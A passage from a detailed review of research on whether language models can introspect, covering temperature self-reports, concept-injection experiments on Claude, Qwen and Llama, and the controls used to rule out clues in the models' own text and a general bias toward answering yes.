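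Even this method could identify the wrong model, because a sentence by another writer may contain many words that the model considers unlikely. The model could then mistake the difference between writers for its own high temperature.

*Me, Myself, and π* provides some evidence of a self-advantage in other tasks, reporting that leading models predict their own behaviour better than peer models do. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model can succeed at such a task by working out the response it would give. That ability would not let it detect how randomly a decoder had been sampling its words.

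### Obstacles to repeating the test

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of either study on newer models, or on models that reason at length before answering. Comșa and Shanahan list Gemini 2.5 as capable of such reasoning, so one of the original four models may have used it. Song and colleagues do not examine the effect of such reasoning.

Some newer models do not let the experimenter vary the temperature. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) notes that GPT-5 has a fixed temperature of 1. Others may accept a setting without applying it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected answers from 105 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, and found that 47 of the routes ignored a request for a temperature of 0. In a temperature experiment, this could make a model's correct report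 of its temperature look like an error. Researchers can avoid the problem by running open-weight models with their own decoder.

Reasoning models would need a further control, because their hidden reasoning can contain signs of the temperature that don't appear in the final answer. If outside judges saw only the answer, the model that wrote it might beat them because it had more text to read. A fair comparison would give the judges the hidden reasoning too.

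## Garbled text and late recognition when concepts are injected into Claude

Unlike temperature, an injected concept can affect a model's report through its activations as well as its text. The best-known experiment on injected concepts is by Lindsey at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and was first published in October 2025. Claude could easily have based its report on its own text in some replies, but it had almost no text to use in others.

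### Fifty concepts and one question

Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, including "dust", "secrecy" and "amphitheaters", and injected each vector back into the layer it came from. A layer can therefore give poor results either because it represents concepts poorly or because later layers make little use of vectors injected there.

The conversation begins with a message from an interpretability researcher, someone who studies how neural networks work internally. The researcher claims they can inject "thoughts" into Claude's mind and says they will do so on half of the trials. After Claude gives a scripted "Ok," the researcher asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" If Claude does, it should also say what the thought is about.

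The injection starts at the line break before this question and continues to the end of the reply. Claude therefore processes the researcher's explanation normally but writes its whole answer with altered activations, so the vector could cause an odd word at many points in the text.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with steering strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at a range of layers, running 50 trials for each combination. Another copy of Claude graded the replies. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine, performed best. Opus 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine production models, the versions Anthropic offers to customers, claimed an injection in 100 control trials.

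Ten successes in fifty trials would be consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 33%, and choosing the best of many combinations of layer and strength tends to favour lucky ones. A model with a false positive rate of 3% would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false positives in 100 trials. But luck cannot plausibly explain the whole gap between the injection trials and the control trials.

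The absence of false positives on control trials depends on training. Base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants, often claimed injections when there were none, and did no better when there was one. Some variants of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also gave many false positives. One variant of Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant", so a model can evidently give a specific report even when there is nothing to detect.

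### From missed concepts to garbled text

When a concept is injected at low strength, Claude usually denies that anything has happened. Some vectors may be too weak to notice, but Lindsey found that Claude failed to report certain concepts even at strengths that were sufficient for others. Claude reported abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" most often.

Injection strengths of 2 and 4 produced the most successes. With "dust" injected at strength 2, Claude wrote that it noticed something unusual and that dust felt artificially prominent. But sometimes the injection visibly affected Claude's text and Claude didn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A reader who knew about the experiment would have guessed the concept immediately from this reply.

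At higher strengths, the injected concept dominates Claude's replies. Claude may describe the concept as something it perceives ("There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust") or lose track of its own identity (after an injection of "vegetables", it replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me"). At still higher strengths, the output becomes garbled. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the useful range between too weak and too strong a "sweet spot".

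The addition formula suggests why. Networks usually rescale the residual-stream vector before each layer uses it, so a large injection shrinks the original vector's share of the result. The original carries the question and the rest of the conversation, which the model needs to answer. Suppose the concept vector is as long as the original and at right angles to it. The original's length is then about 71% of the combined vector's at a strength of 1, 45% at 2, and only 12% at 8.

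The strongest injections therefore leave the clearest clues in the text while making the model least able to use them. Similarly, Gemini wrote eccentric text at a high temperature without concluding anything from it. Late recognition requires a reply odd enough to provide a clue but coherent enough for the model to comment on it.

### The amphitheaters reply

One such reply followed an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer. Claude first denied detecting an injected thought. It then wrote, "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters", broke off with "wait, that's odd", and changed its answer to yes, naming amphitheaters as the injected thought.

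The stray word came first. The vector raised the scores of "amphitheaters" and perhaps of related words throughout the reply, but this matters only where many next words are plausible. Suppose the injection multiplies the odds of "amphitheaters" by 20,000. In the middle of a stock phrase, where the word's normal probability might be one in a billion, it would appear only about once in 50,000 draws. After "my typical", its normal probability might be one in 100,000, and the injection would raise that to about 17%.

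Once the written word was in the context window, every layer of the network processed it. An injection in a late layer, by contrast, has only a few layers left in which to affect the answer. This may be why Lindsey saw late recognition especially with injections in later layers.

The word also made no sense in its sentence. Claude's training data probably contain many passages in which people notice a slip and correct it, so "wait" is a natural continuation. The researcher had also already supplied an explanation for the slip. Suppose a stray noun like this appears in one in ten replies with an injection, but only one in ten thousand without. A reader who started at even odds would then consider an injection a thousand times more likely than not after seeing the noun. The noun also identifies the concept, so an outsider could have worked out both parts of Claude's final answer from the transcript: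 that a concept was injected, and which one.

This does not prove that Claude did so. The injection was still active when it wrote "wait", and an internal signal could have built up over several tokens. Claude said that the word had appeared in its mind in an unusual way and did not arise naturally from the conversation. Its account of how the word appeared may be a confabulation, and anyone can check whether the word fits the conversation by reading the reply. A better test would give an uninjected copy of Claude the same reply up to the stray word. If the copy changed its answer about as often, the word alone could explain the reversal.

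Anthropic had seen late recognition before. In 2024 it released a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, in which a similar intervention made the model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, the model did not seem aware of the obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly.

### Llama corrects itself without an injection

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like this on models that abandon an off-topic answer and start again, a behaviour they call endogenous steering resistance. They didn't warn the models about injections or ask about their internal states. The models answered 38 ordinary requests, such as how to organise a closet, while the researchers steered them toward an unrelated concept at every generated token.

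Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the five models. When asked how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions, it began to discuss standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation that still included a law from optics. The model restarted in 7.4% of its replies. In 3.8% of its replies, the final attempt was better than the first, compared with less than 1% for each of the other models. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

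To find out what prompted the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies that Llama had written under steering. They had an unsteered copy continue these openings as its own replies. The copy had no injected vector to sense, so it could notice a problem only by reading the text. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of trials, depending on how much text it was given.

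Matched steered runs produced restarts only 2% to 3% of the time. Corrections improved the answer about 95% of the time without steering, compared with about 50% with it. But the restart rates are not fully comparable, because the researchers needed long stretches of off-topic text and so left out prompts on which the steered model had corrected itself early. In the main experiment, the steered model's rate was 7.4%, close to the bottom of the copy's range.

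The test shows that the off-topic text is a sufficient cue, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from steering. The steered model may also have had an internal signal but been less able to act on it. Steering also makes off-topic words more probable, so the digression may have been less surprising to the steered model than to the unsteered copy. Measuring the contribution of steering would require giving the same opening to two copies and steering only one.

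Other results also fit a mechanism that compares an answer with the question. McKenzie and colleagues had Llama process its unsteered answers paired with the right or wrong questions, and looked for internal features, or recurring patterns of activation, that differed between the two. Suppressing 26 such features during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while suppressing similar features chosen at random did not lower it. However, about half of the 26 features were no more active for mismatched answers.

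The preceding text explains less of what happened after Llama restarted. The researchers scored how relevant Llama's continuations were while steering remained on. The average was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening, and 54.5 when Llama continued from its own correction. The higher score after a correction could involve an internal response to steering, but an explicit correction may also be better context than an ordinary opening.

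Restarts also rose from 7.4% to 31.7% when the prompt told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Lindsey's prompt likewise gives Claude a reason to look for something out of place, so Claude may be more likely to notice a stray word there than in ordinary conversation. But Llama's results cannot show how often Claude noticed one.

### Detection before naming

Lindsey's internality criterion rules out reports that depend on sampled output. Under the criterion, a report also does not demonstrate introspective awareness if someone could infer it from the model's earlier output. The amphitheaters reply therefore does not meet the criterion, even if Claude did rely on an internal signal.

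To pass under the grading rules, Claude's reply must be coherent, claim detection before or along with the concept word, and identify the right concept or a closely related one. A reply that begins with the concept word or a closely related word fails automatically. Garbled replies and denials like the one about the ocean also fail.

The phrase "along with" leaves some room for doubt. Lindsey's list of replies that the grader should accept includes "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the concept word. A model could produce that sentence without detecting anything, like the network in Lindsey's example that ends up saying "love". The 20% success rate does not separate such replies from those that begin with a clear yes.

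The grader also checks for the concept word and words close to it, but not for a change in style. In one successful reply to an injection of "poetry", Claude claimed to detect a thought and compared it to "a gentle intrusion or a whisper". It then suggested the thought might be about language, or perhaps poetry. By that point the lyrical wording was in the context window and could have helped Claude choose the answer, though Claude had claimed detection in its first few words.

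Detection and identification can therefore have different causes within one reply. An internal effect might produce the "yes", while the text that follows helps the model identify the concept. This distinction matters more given later studies, which found that Qwen and Llama models can detect an injection but often name the wrong concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments leaves much less room for clues in the text. The injection covers only the tokens of an unrelated sentence in the prompt, and Claude must immediately say, in at most five tokens, what word it thinks about when reading that sentence. When a grader matched each answer to one of ten words, every model scored well above the 10% expected by chance. Every model could also copy the original sentence on request. So the vector can influence the answer without a long reply that contains hints. But answering the question does not require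 the model to detect anything unusual.

### What Claude could know after one word

The strongest evidence for detection in the main experiment is how early in its reply Claude says whether it detects something. Lindsey's examples of successful replies open with phrases like "Yes, I detect", "I do detect" and "I notice something unusual". A typical denial opens with "I don't detect".

When Claude's first word is "yes", it has no earlier output of its own to read. A reply that begins "I do detect" differs from a denial at the second word, when Claude has written only "I". Someone who saw only the prompt and that word would have no basis for guessing whether this was an injection trial. Yet such openings appeared on injection trials and never in the 100 controls, so the vector must have changed the odds of a positive answer through the activations.

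Subtle oddities cannot explain replies that open with the claim, because no earlier text exists to contain them. They could still explain replies in which a sentence or two of description comes before the claim. A stricter version of the experiment could count only claims made within the first few words and report how often later claims differed.

An early "yes" could still come from a general bias toward saying yes or from a tendency to mention the concept. Lindsey ran several checks for these possibilities.

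### Does an injection just encourage Claude to say yes?

The first check used 20 questions whose correct answer was no. Half were factual, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and half were about Claude, such as whether it gets tired. Injecting the same vectors did not make Claude answer yes more often. At high strengths, Claude sometimes gave incoherent answers that were neither yes nor no, but this did not happen at the strength of 2 used in the main experiment.

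This is evidence against a large, general shift toward yes, but the check could miss a smaller one. Claude is probably much more certain that it isn't human than that nobody has injected a thought, especially after being told that half of the trials include an injection. Suppose its actual false positive rate on the detection question is 3%. Raising that to 20% requires multiplying the odds of "yes" by about eight. If Claude normally had a one in 10,000 chance of calling itself human, the same shift would raise it only to about one in 1,250, which the check would almost certainly miss. If the actual false positive rate were one in 1,000 instead, reaching 20% would require multiplying the odds by 250, and a shift that large would be easier to notice on the other questions.

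Comparing the scores of "yes" and "no" can reveal a push toward "yes" even when the sampled answer stays the same. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a test by Godet of a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model. Steering shifted the scores toward "yes" by similar amounts for a question about introspection and for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, which supports the bias explanation for that model. But in a later test without yes-or-no answers, Godet found that the model still detected injections better than chance.

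Lindsey's second check tested whether Claude was claiming detection because the injection made it inclined to mention the concept. The original question gives Claude a reason to name a concept only if it claims detection. The new version told Claude to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept, such as amphitheaters, after either answer. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. A modest decline would be hard to see in so few trials, but the result is difficult to explain if Claude had been saying yes mainly so that it could mention the concept.

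*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeats this check with a Gemma model and a larger Qwen model. Both still detected some injections, with no false positives. The researchers also set a reward for detection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. The models still detected injections, although answering "yes" no longer gave them a good opportunity to name the injected concept.

### Random vectors and vague questions

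The direction of an injected vector matters as well as its size. If any disturbance were enough, random vectors should work about as well as concept vectors, but Opus 4.1 noticed them only when they were as long as a concept vector at a strength of 8. Even then it reported an injection in just 9 of 100 trials. Those 9 reports could come from a general sense that something was wrong. But concept vectors of that size often disrupt the text, so there is more reason here than at a strength of 2 to suspect that the model relied on clues in its own output.

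At a strength of 4, a reversed concept vector worked about as well as the original. On trials with random or reversed vectors, Claude named words such as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "home", with no apparent pattern. It may have noticed an unusual state and then made up the content. But nobody knows what these vectors represent in the model, so there is no correct answer to compare with the words it named.

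In the last check, Claude was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of the experiment. Injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42% (21 of 50 trials), but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspective awareness of the concept. In one of them, after an injection of "amphitheaters", Claude said yes, then described "architectural spaces" and finally mentioned amphitheaters. This was the reverse of the order in the late-recognition reply, but the architectural imagery could still have helped Claude reach the word.

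The additional affirmative answers have at least two possible explanations. Claude may have registered a disturbance without being able to say what it was, or the injection may have made it more likely to say "yes" in general, and the 20 unrelated questions were too easy to reveal this bias. Claude often claimed unusual experiences even without an injection, so a "yes" to this vague question is much weaker evidence than a "yes" to the original. The Gemma and Qwen models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also had more false positives and fewer correct detections when the prompt did not mention injections.

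### Later Claude models

Lindsey finished the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a detection rate for that model or any later Claude, so it is unclear whether newer models succeed more often or whether their successful replies still begin with a claim of detection.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens and applies it to Sonnet 4.5. For each single-token word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much the current activations increase the model's likelihood of saying that word, either immediately or later, whereas the logit lens covers only the next token.

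The method picked up traces of the model monitoring its own behaviour. For example, when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the word "damn" appeared in the readings, and it did not have to appear in the reply. This is not a report of an injected concept, but the same method could help with late recognition. In a case like the amphitheaters reply, researchers could check whether words such as "odd" or "wait" became prominent in the readings before Claude wrote the stray word or only afterward.

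## Qwen and Llama notice an injection but often name the wrong concept

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot inject concepts into it. In a paper released in March 2026 and revised in April, Lederman and Mahowald instead repeated Lindsey's test on two large models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both models claimed to detect injections far more often than they named the right concept.

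### 821 concepts and a favourite wrong answer

Lederman and Mahowald used Lindsey's prompt and 50 words, plus 771 common English nouns. They injected each of the 821 concepts at many layers and several steering strengths. Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, graded the replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of correct identification | 13.9% | 12.9% |
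| False positives on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

A model's peak detection and naming rates may come from different layers, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of detections in which the model named the right concept. There were also few control trials. A model with a 10% false positive rate would still have about a 4% chance of producing no false positives in 30 trials, though even that rate would be far below the detection peaks.

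"Apple" was not among the 821 concepts. The grader accepted related words, so "apple" might have passed as a correct answer for "banana" or "cherry", but few of the concepts are that close. Qwen seems to guess "apple" because it already tends to produce that word. When Lederman and Mahowald asked the unsteered model to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama gave "apple" only 0.01% for the same prompt, and it was still Llama's most common wrong guess. One variant of Claude Opus 4 also favoured "apple" when it falsely claimed an injection.

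Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection in these models is "content-agnostic": a model can detect that something is wrong without identifying what. It then guesses a common, concrete word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, who explained their own behaviour with plausible guesses.

### Rates that leave out garbled replies

The percentages in the table are calculated from coherent replies only. Lindsey keeps every trial in the total and makes coherence one of the conditions for success. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 injection trials, 60 replies are garbled, and 20 of the other 40 claim detection. The detection rate is then 20% across all trials but 50% across coherent replies.

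Claude's success rate of about 20% also required naming the right concept, so the comparable figure for Qwen is 13.9%, not 53.9%. Counting every trial would lower Qwen's figure further.

Dropping garbled replies removes many cases where a model wrote several lines of nonsense before claiming an injection. In those cases, the model might have inferred the injection from its own nonsense.

It may also remove good evidence. The grader judged whole replies and classed excessive repetition as garbled, so a reply that opened with a clear "yes" and then became too repetitive could be excluded, even though the model made its claim before the repetition began.

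The remaining replies may also be atypical. They may come from concepts whose vectors disturb the model least, in which case the filtered rate would understate how often models notice an injection. Or models may be more likely to notice an injection when they stay coherent, which would make the rate too high. In the invented example, the true rate would be 20% if none of the 60 garbled trials involved detection and 80% if all of them did.

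How much this matters depends on the layer. Qwen's replies stayed highly coherent when the injection was in an early or middle layer and not too strong. Lederman and Mahowald report about 700 to 800 coherent replies for a typical combination of layer and strength. If Qwen's detection peak came from such a combination, the rate over all 821 trials would still be between about 46% and 53%.

Coherence collapsed when they injected at a strength of 6 beyond layer 80. For Llama, they kept strengths at which at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer. At the worst layers, a rate could therefore be based on about 41 concepts, and comparisons between layers could involve different sets of concepts.

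### A stray word in plain view

Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept word, so a model about to receive the "blood" vector seemed to have just said "Blood." for no reason. The experimenter controls this visible trace and can include it with or without an injection.

The stray word alone never led either model to claim that it detected a thought about itself. When combined with an injection, the word raised detection by 11 to 17 percentage points for Qwen and 8 to 13 for Llama, depending on the injection's strength.

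The stray word helped more with naming the concept than with detecting the injection. Qwen's rate of correct identification rose from 10.5% to 30.9% for injections at layer 65, and Llama's rose from 4.5% to 17.1% for injections at layer 50. These were the largest gains. In percentage points they were only slightly larger than the gains in detection, but the identification rate roughly tripled for Qwen and nearly quadrupled for Llama.

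Identification may have improved so much because a model with the answer in its context window could copy it. More surprisingly, Qwen still failed to name the concept in about 69% of coherent replies.

Lederman and Mahowald used the same experiment to test probability matching, the proposal that a steered model detects an anomaly because ordinary text looks unusual to it. For example, the researcher's message and the plain "Ok." might seem out of place to a model with "blood" in its activations.

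On this account, replacing "Ok." with "Blood." should make steered models claim detection less often, because the word fits what they now predict, but they claimed it more often. The account also implies that "Blood." should be out of place for an unsteered model and lead it to claim an injection, which neither model did. The first result is a weaker test than it seems, because the rest of the prompt still had nothing to do with blood. One fitting word might therefore not lower detection by much, though it should not have raised it.

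The researchers also gave each model a transcript in which another model said the stray word, and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. Without steering, Qwen said yes 58% of the time and Llama 29%. Under steering, Qwen's rate fell to as low as 34%, while Llama's rose slightly. Steering therefore seemed to make the word look more normal to Qwen, even though Qwen reported injected thoughts in itself more often.

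This comparison suggests that the clue is easy to read, which strengthens the case that unsteered models did not use it when judging themselves. But the two questions were worded differently. Qwen was asked what it believed about the other model "based on the above conversation", which invites an inference from the text. When the question was about itself, it was asked whether it could "detect" a thought. An unsteered model might notice its own stray word and still say no because it takes the question to be about sensing something.

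### Switching off the injection before the reply

In the main experiment, as in Lindsey's, the injection continued throughout the reply. Lederman and Mahowald also ran a version in which the injection stopped at the end of the prompt. They tested Qwen at every layer with a strength of 6, the strength at which it had named the most concepts.

Detection hardly changed, but correct mentions of the concept fell sharply, especially for injections in the middle and later layers, where such mentions had been most common.

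Detection in Qwen therefore doesn't need steering during the reply. The injection had altered the keys and values stored for the prompt, so the model still had a changed internal state to draw on. Identifying the concept depended much more on what happened while the model was writing.

The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the trials four times at layers 20, 25, 30 and 35, with strengths of 5 and 6, and counted the words before each guess. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. That is nearly as early as the sentence allows, since "apple" is the twelfth word of "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The injected thought is about apple". Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

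At layer 35, Qwen typically wrote about thirty more words before a correct name than before a wrong one, and the vector was influencing its output throughout. This resembles Claude's reply to the "poetry" injection, in which lyrical description came before the name. At layer 20 the difference was only about three words, too few for much description, so correct names there may depend less on clues in the reply.

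The delay could also arise because a reply that says "apple" at word 12 usually makes no further guess. The correct name is therefore more likely to appear in replies that say more before guessing. Correct names would then come later on average than wrong ones, even if the extra words contained no clues.

Lederman and Mahowald add that Qwen named the concept correctly every time in only 9 of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength. They argue that a model with access to the concept should identify it as consistently as it detects the injection. But the low count partly follows from Qwen's low average accuracy. If Qwen had a one in five chance of naming a concept correctly, it would get four right in a row in about one of every 625 combinations, or roughly 10 of 6,568.

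### Two ways an active injection can supply the name

An injection that continues during the reply can help the model name the concept without leaving any clue in the text. When the reply reaches "the injected thought is about", the vector is still making the word for its concept more likely. *Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post that tests 14 open models, calls this concept leakage. Lindsey's example of a network that ends up saying "love" shows the same problem.

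Leakage could lead a model to name the right concept occasionally without any knowledge of it. Suppose an unsteered Qwen would give the right word a probability of 0.1% after "the injected thought is about", and the injection multiplies that word's odds by 100. Qwen would then say the right word about 9% of the time and mostly say "apple" otherwise.

Switching off the injection before the reply weakens both leakage and clues in the reply, so it cannot show which mattered more. An experimenter could separate them by letting the steered model write its description, switching off the injection just before the name, and having an unsteered copy continue the same text. If the copy named the concept as often as the steered model did, the text alone would be enough to identify the concept.

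The post also tests identification without asking the model to name the concept. The prompt mentions one concept, such as oceans, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought about it. The injected vector is for either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. A model that could identify the injected concept should be much more likely to answer yes when the two match. Across 50 concepts, none of the 14 models, including Qwen3-235B, showed a statistically significant difference.

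The test measures the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no" for the first word of the reply, before the model has written any text it could draw on. Whether the vector matched the prompt did not seem to affect this difference.

A researcher on the Pearson-Vogel et al. study objected in the comments that steering stays on while the model answers in the post's experiments. In their own study, the researchers steer the model only during an earlier part of the conversation and turn steering off before the reply. They report that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model can still identify the concept. The commenter argues that when the model names the concept correctly under these conditions, the only plausible explanation is introspection on the stored keys and values.

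Their setup removes the direct boost to the name during the reply. But altered keys and values can still make a word more likely without the model recognising anything, just as mentioning oceans earlier in a conversation makes "ocean" more likely later. The two results need not conflict, because correct names became rarer but did not necessarily disappear when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection. Some information about the concept may remain in the stored values, and steered writing may add a good deal more.

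Prompts that limit free writing have produced mixed evidence that models know which concept was injected. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B named the concept on 20% of trials with Anthropic's original procedure, but did far worse when it had to pick the concept from a list. A model that knew the concept should usually find a list easier, though a small model may also have trouble with an unfamiliar format.

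*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applied concept injection to models that process images as well as text. The models had to fill in three one-word fields: the main object they saw, whether they detected an injection, and the injected concept. This left no room for a description that might gradually reveal the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the injections but named the concept in only 3.3%. Not all open models show this gap between detection and identification; Gemma-3-27B was a counterexample.

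*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether models report injected pain states, and found the same split between detection and identification in the only condition in which Llama detected anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the two abilities to different circuits in different layers.

### Steered models also say that another model was injected

Even if detection does not depend on text the model has written, it could still reflect a general tendency to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald originally thought that comparing reports about the model itself with reports about someone else gave them strong evidence against this explanation.

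In the comparison, Lederman and Mahowald steered a model while showing it a transcript of the test with another model. The other model said only "Ok." and the transcript ended at the researcher's question, so it contained no sign of an injection. A model that could sense its own state and knew whose state it was should have said no about the other model. When the steering was applied in early layers, models said yes about the other model much less often than about themselves. In March, Lederman and Mahowald called this evidence of "direct access".

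In later layers, the two rates were much closer, and at some strengths the models said yes about the other model more often than about themselves. Those claims had no basis in the transcript. They could come from a bias toward saying yes, or from a real internal signal that the model attributed to the wrong subject. Zakharova warned that a model judging temperature by its text might be describing some other model. Here the models made a similar mistake without any misleading text.

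By April, the researchers had also lost confidence in the result for early layers. They had asked about the other model at the end of one long message containing the whole transcript, but had asked about the model itself in a short live conversation. They wrote long versions of the question about the model itself, replacing "another AI model" with "yourself". One version asked whether Qwen detected a thought "now", based on its current internals. All the long versions produced low detection rates in early layers, similar to those for the question about another model.

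Lederman and Mahowald conclude that prompt length caused the gap. The long versions also differed in presenting the exchange as a quoted conversation, so the format may also have contributed. Either way, the original gap does not show that Qwen distinguished itself from another model.

They then tried a short prompt about another model. It addressed Qwen by name and put the second model's words in a separate role called "Chat". With this prompt, Qwen reported injections in Chat far more often than with the long version, but in many cases still less often than it reported them in itself. The remaining gap supports direct access, but the researchers give it limited weight because small changes in the prompt had such large effects and because Qwen had never been trained on conversations with a "Chat" role.

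The visible conversation gave steered Qwen no reason to say yes, whether about itself or about Chat, so even with the revision, the text doesn't explain its answers. The dispute is over whether the changed activations gave the model information about its state or merely made certain claims more likely.

### Fruit, hands and a cow's mind

To measure bias more directly, Lederman and Mahowald expanded Lindsey's check with unrelated questions. They took the ten concepts each model had detected most often and injected them while asking 20 questions that should normally get a "no". They ran 750 trials per question on each model.

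Of the questions Qwen had answered "no" without steering, only the one about having a special interest in fruits drew many false "yes" answers, on 22.7% of trials. This may be related to its habit of saying "apple". Llama said that snakes have eyelids on 11.2% of trials. Otherwise, false "yes" answers stayed below 3%. As in Lindsey's check, this is evidence only against a large, general push toward "yes".

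Qwen made more errors on questions closer to the original. One prompt in the revised paper states that half of the trials will involve some experience, such as having hands, feeling touch or seeing the user's face, and then asks about that experience. At one setting, Qwen claimed on 29% of trials to feel that it had hands. Another prompt kept the explanation of the injection experiment but asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without steering, but with steering at layer 30, the worst layer, it said yes on 12% to 16% of trials.

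These answers cannot be correct detections, so some of Qwen's claims about injected thoughts are probably false for the same reason. Qwen affirmed injected thoughts more often, 30% to 60% of the time with comparable settings. Lederman and Mahowald take this difference as a sign of some real access, because the model was more likely to affirm something the experimenter could have done than something impossible.

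*Introspection or entropy?* offers another explanation for that difference. Its results suggest that an injection reduces the gap between the scores of "yes" and "no", making the model less certain of either answer. In this invented example, an injection halves the gap for two questions:

| Question | Score of "yes" minus "no" | Chance of "yes" | After the gap halves | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
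| Is the Earth flat? | −8 | 0.03% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3 | 4.7% | −1.5 | 18% |

Although the scores moved more on the flat Earth question, the answers changed mainly on the injection question. A model would show this pattern, which Lederman and Mahowald found, if it were more confident that it has no hands than that it has no injected thought, even without any access to its internal states.

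When the post compared changes in scores instead of answers, the detection question's average advantage over factual questions was close to zero, but the models differed widely. Qwen-1.7B and a three-billion-parameter Llama moved much further toward "yes" on the detection question, while Qwen-32B and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model moved further on factual questions.

The post then reversed the questions so that the normal answer was "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. A general bias toward "yes" would leave that answer unchanged or strengthen it. Injection instead made several models more likely to answer "no", as a loss of certainty would. Qwen3-235B shifted toward "no" both on such facts and when asked whether an injection trial was a control, so its shift toward the correct answer on the second question is weak evidence that it had detected anything. The results were mixed,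 though, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen became more likely to say that an injection trial was a control.

A simple loss of certainty shrinks the gap, which can bring the chance of "yes" close to 50% but never above it. Qwen's detection rate peaks slightly higher, at 53.9%, but this is the highest of many rates and leaves out incoherent replies, so it doesn't settle whether loss of certainty explains the result. That explanation would be much harder to defend for a model that reliably claimed detection on, say, 80% of coherent trials while keeping its false positives near zero.

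Even if the detection signal is real, the model may be responding to damage from the injection rather than to a foreign concept. The usual control is a random vector of equal length, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that equal length does not mean equal damage, so a random vector may go unnoticed only because it disturbs the model less. A fairer control would match concept and random vectors by how often they garble the reply, using the trials that a coherence filter discards.

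## Detection signals measured before the model has written anything

Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen still detected injections that had stopped before its reply began. But they graded whole replies, and Qwen could read its own words as it wrote them. A stricter test is to stop the injection, ask the question, and measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the model generates a word, so that its answer can't be based on anything in its reply.

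### How an injection outlasts the steering

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. Each trial opens with a user message that explains the experiment, followed by a preset reply. While the model processes this first exchange, the researchers add a concept vector in layers 21 to 42. They then remove the vector and send a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. They begin the model's answer with "The answer is" and record the probabilities for the next word. The model never samples a word while the vector is present, and the text is the same with and without an injection.

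What survives of the injection is in the stored keys and values. A token's key affects how much attention later tokens pay to it, and its value is the information they receive from it. Each attention head, one of many small units that do this in parallel, passes on a weighted sum:

output = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + … + a_n·v_n

Here v_i is the value stored at position i, and a_i is the share of the current token's attention that goes to that position. Suppose the last word of "The answer is" gives 5% of its attention to a token in the first message, and the injection had changed that token's value from (1, 0) to (1, 4). The head's output shifts by 0.05 × (0, 4) = (0, 0.2), even though the vector is no longer being injected and the text is unchanged. Changed keys also alter the shares of attention. Many heads and tokens contribute similar shifts.

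The first message in the prompt states that a concept "has been injected into this message", in control trials as well as injection trials. A model that relied on this statement would always answer yes, so the statement can't explain a difference in answers between the two kinds of trial.

### A "yes" that fades in the final layers

With no further information in the prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so nearly all sampled answers would have been denials. The researchers then added a document to the first message. It argued that models can introspect, described how keys and values carry information forward, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one.

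The document raised the odds of "yes" about fourfold on control trials. The same increase in odds on injection trials would have taken the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to only about 1.2%. The actual increase was larger, so the document must also have changed how strongly the injection affected the answer.

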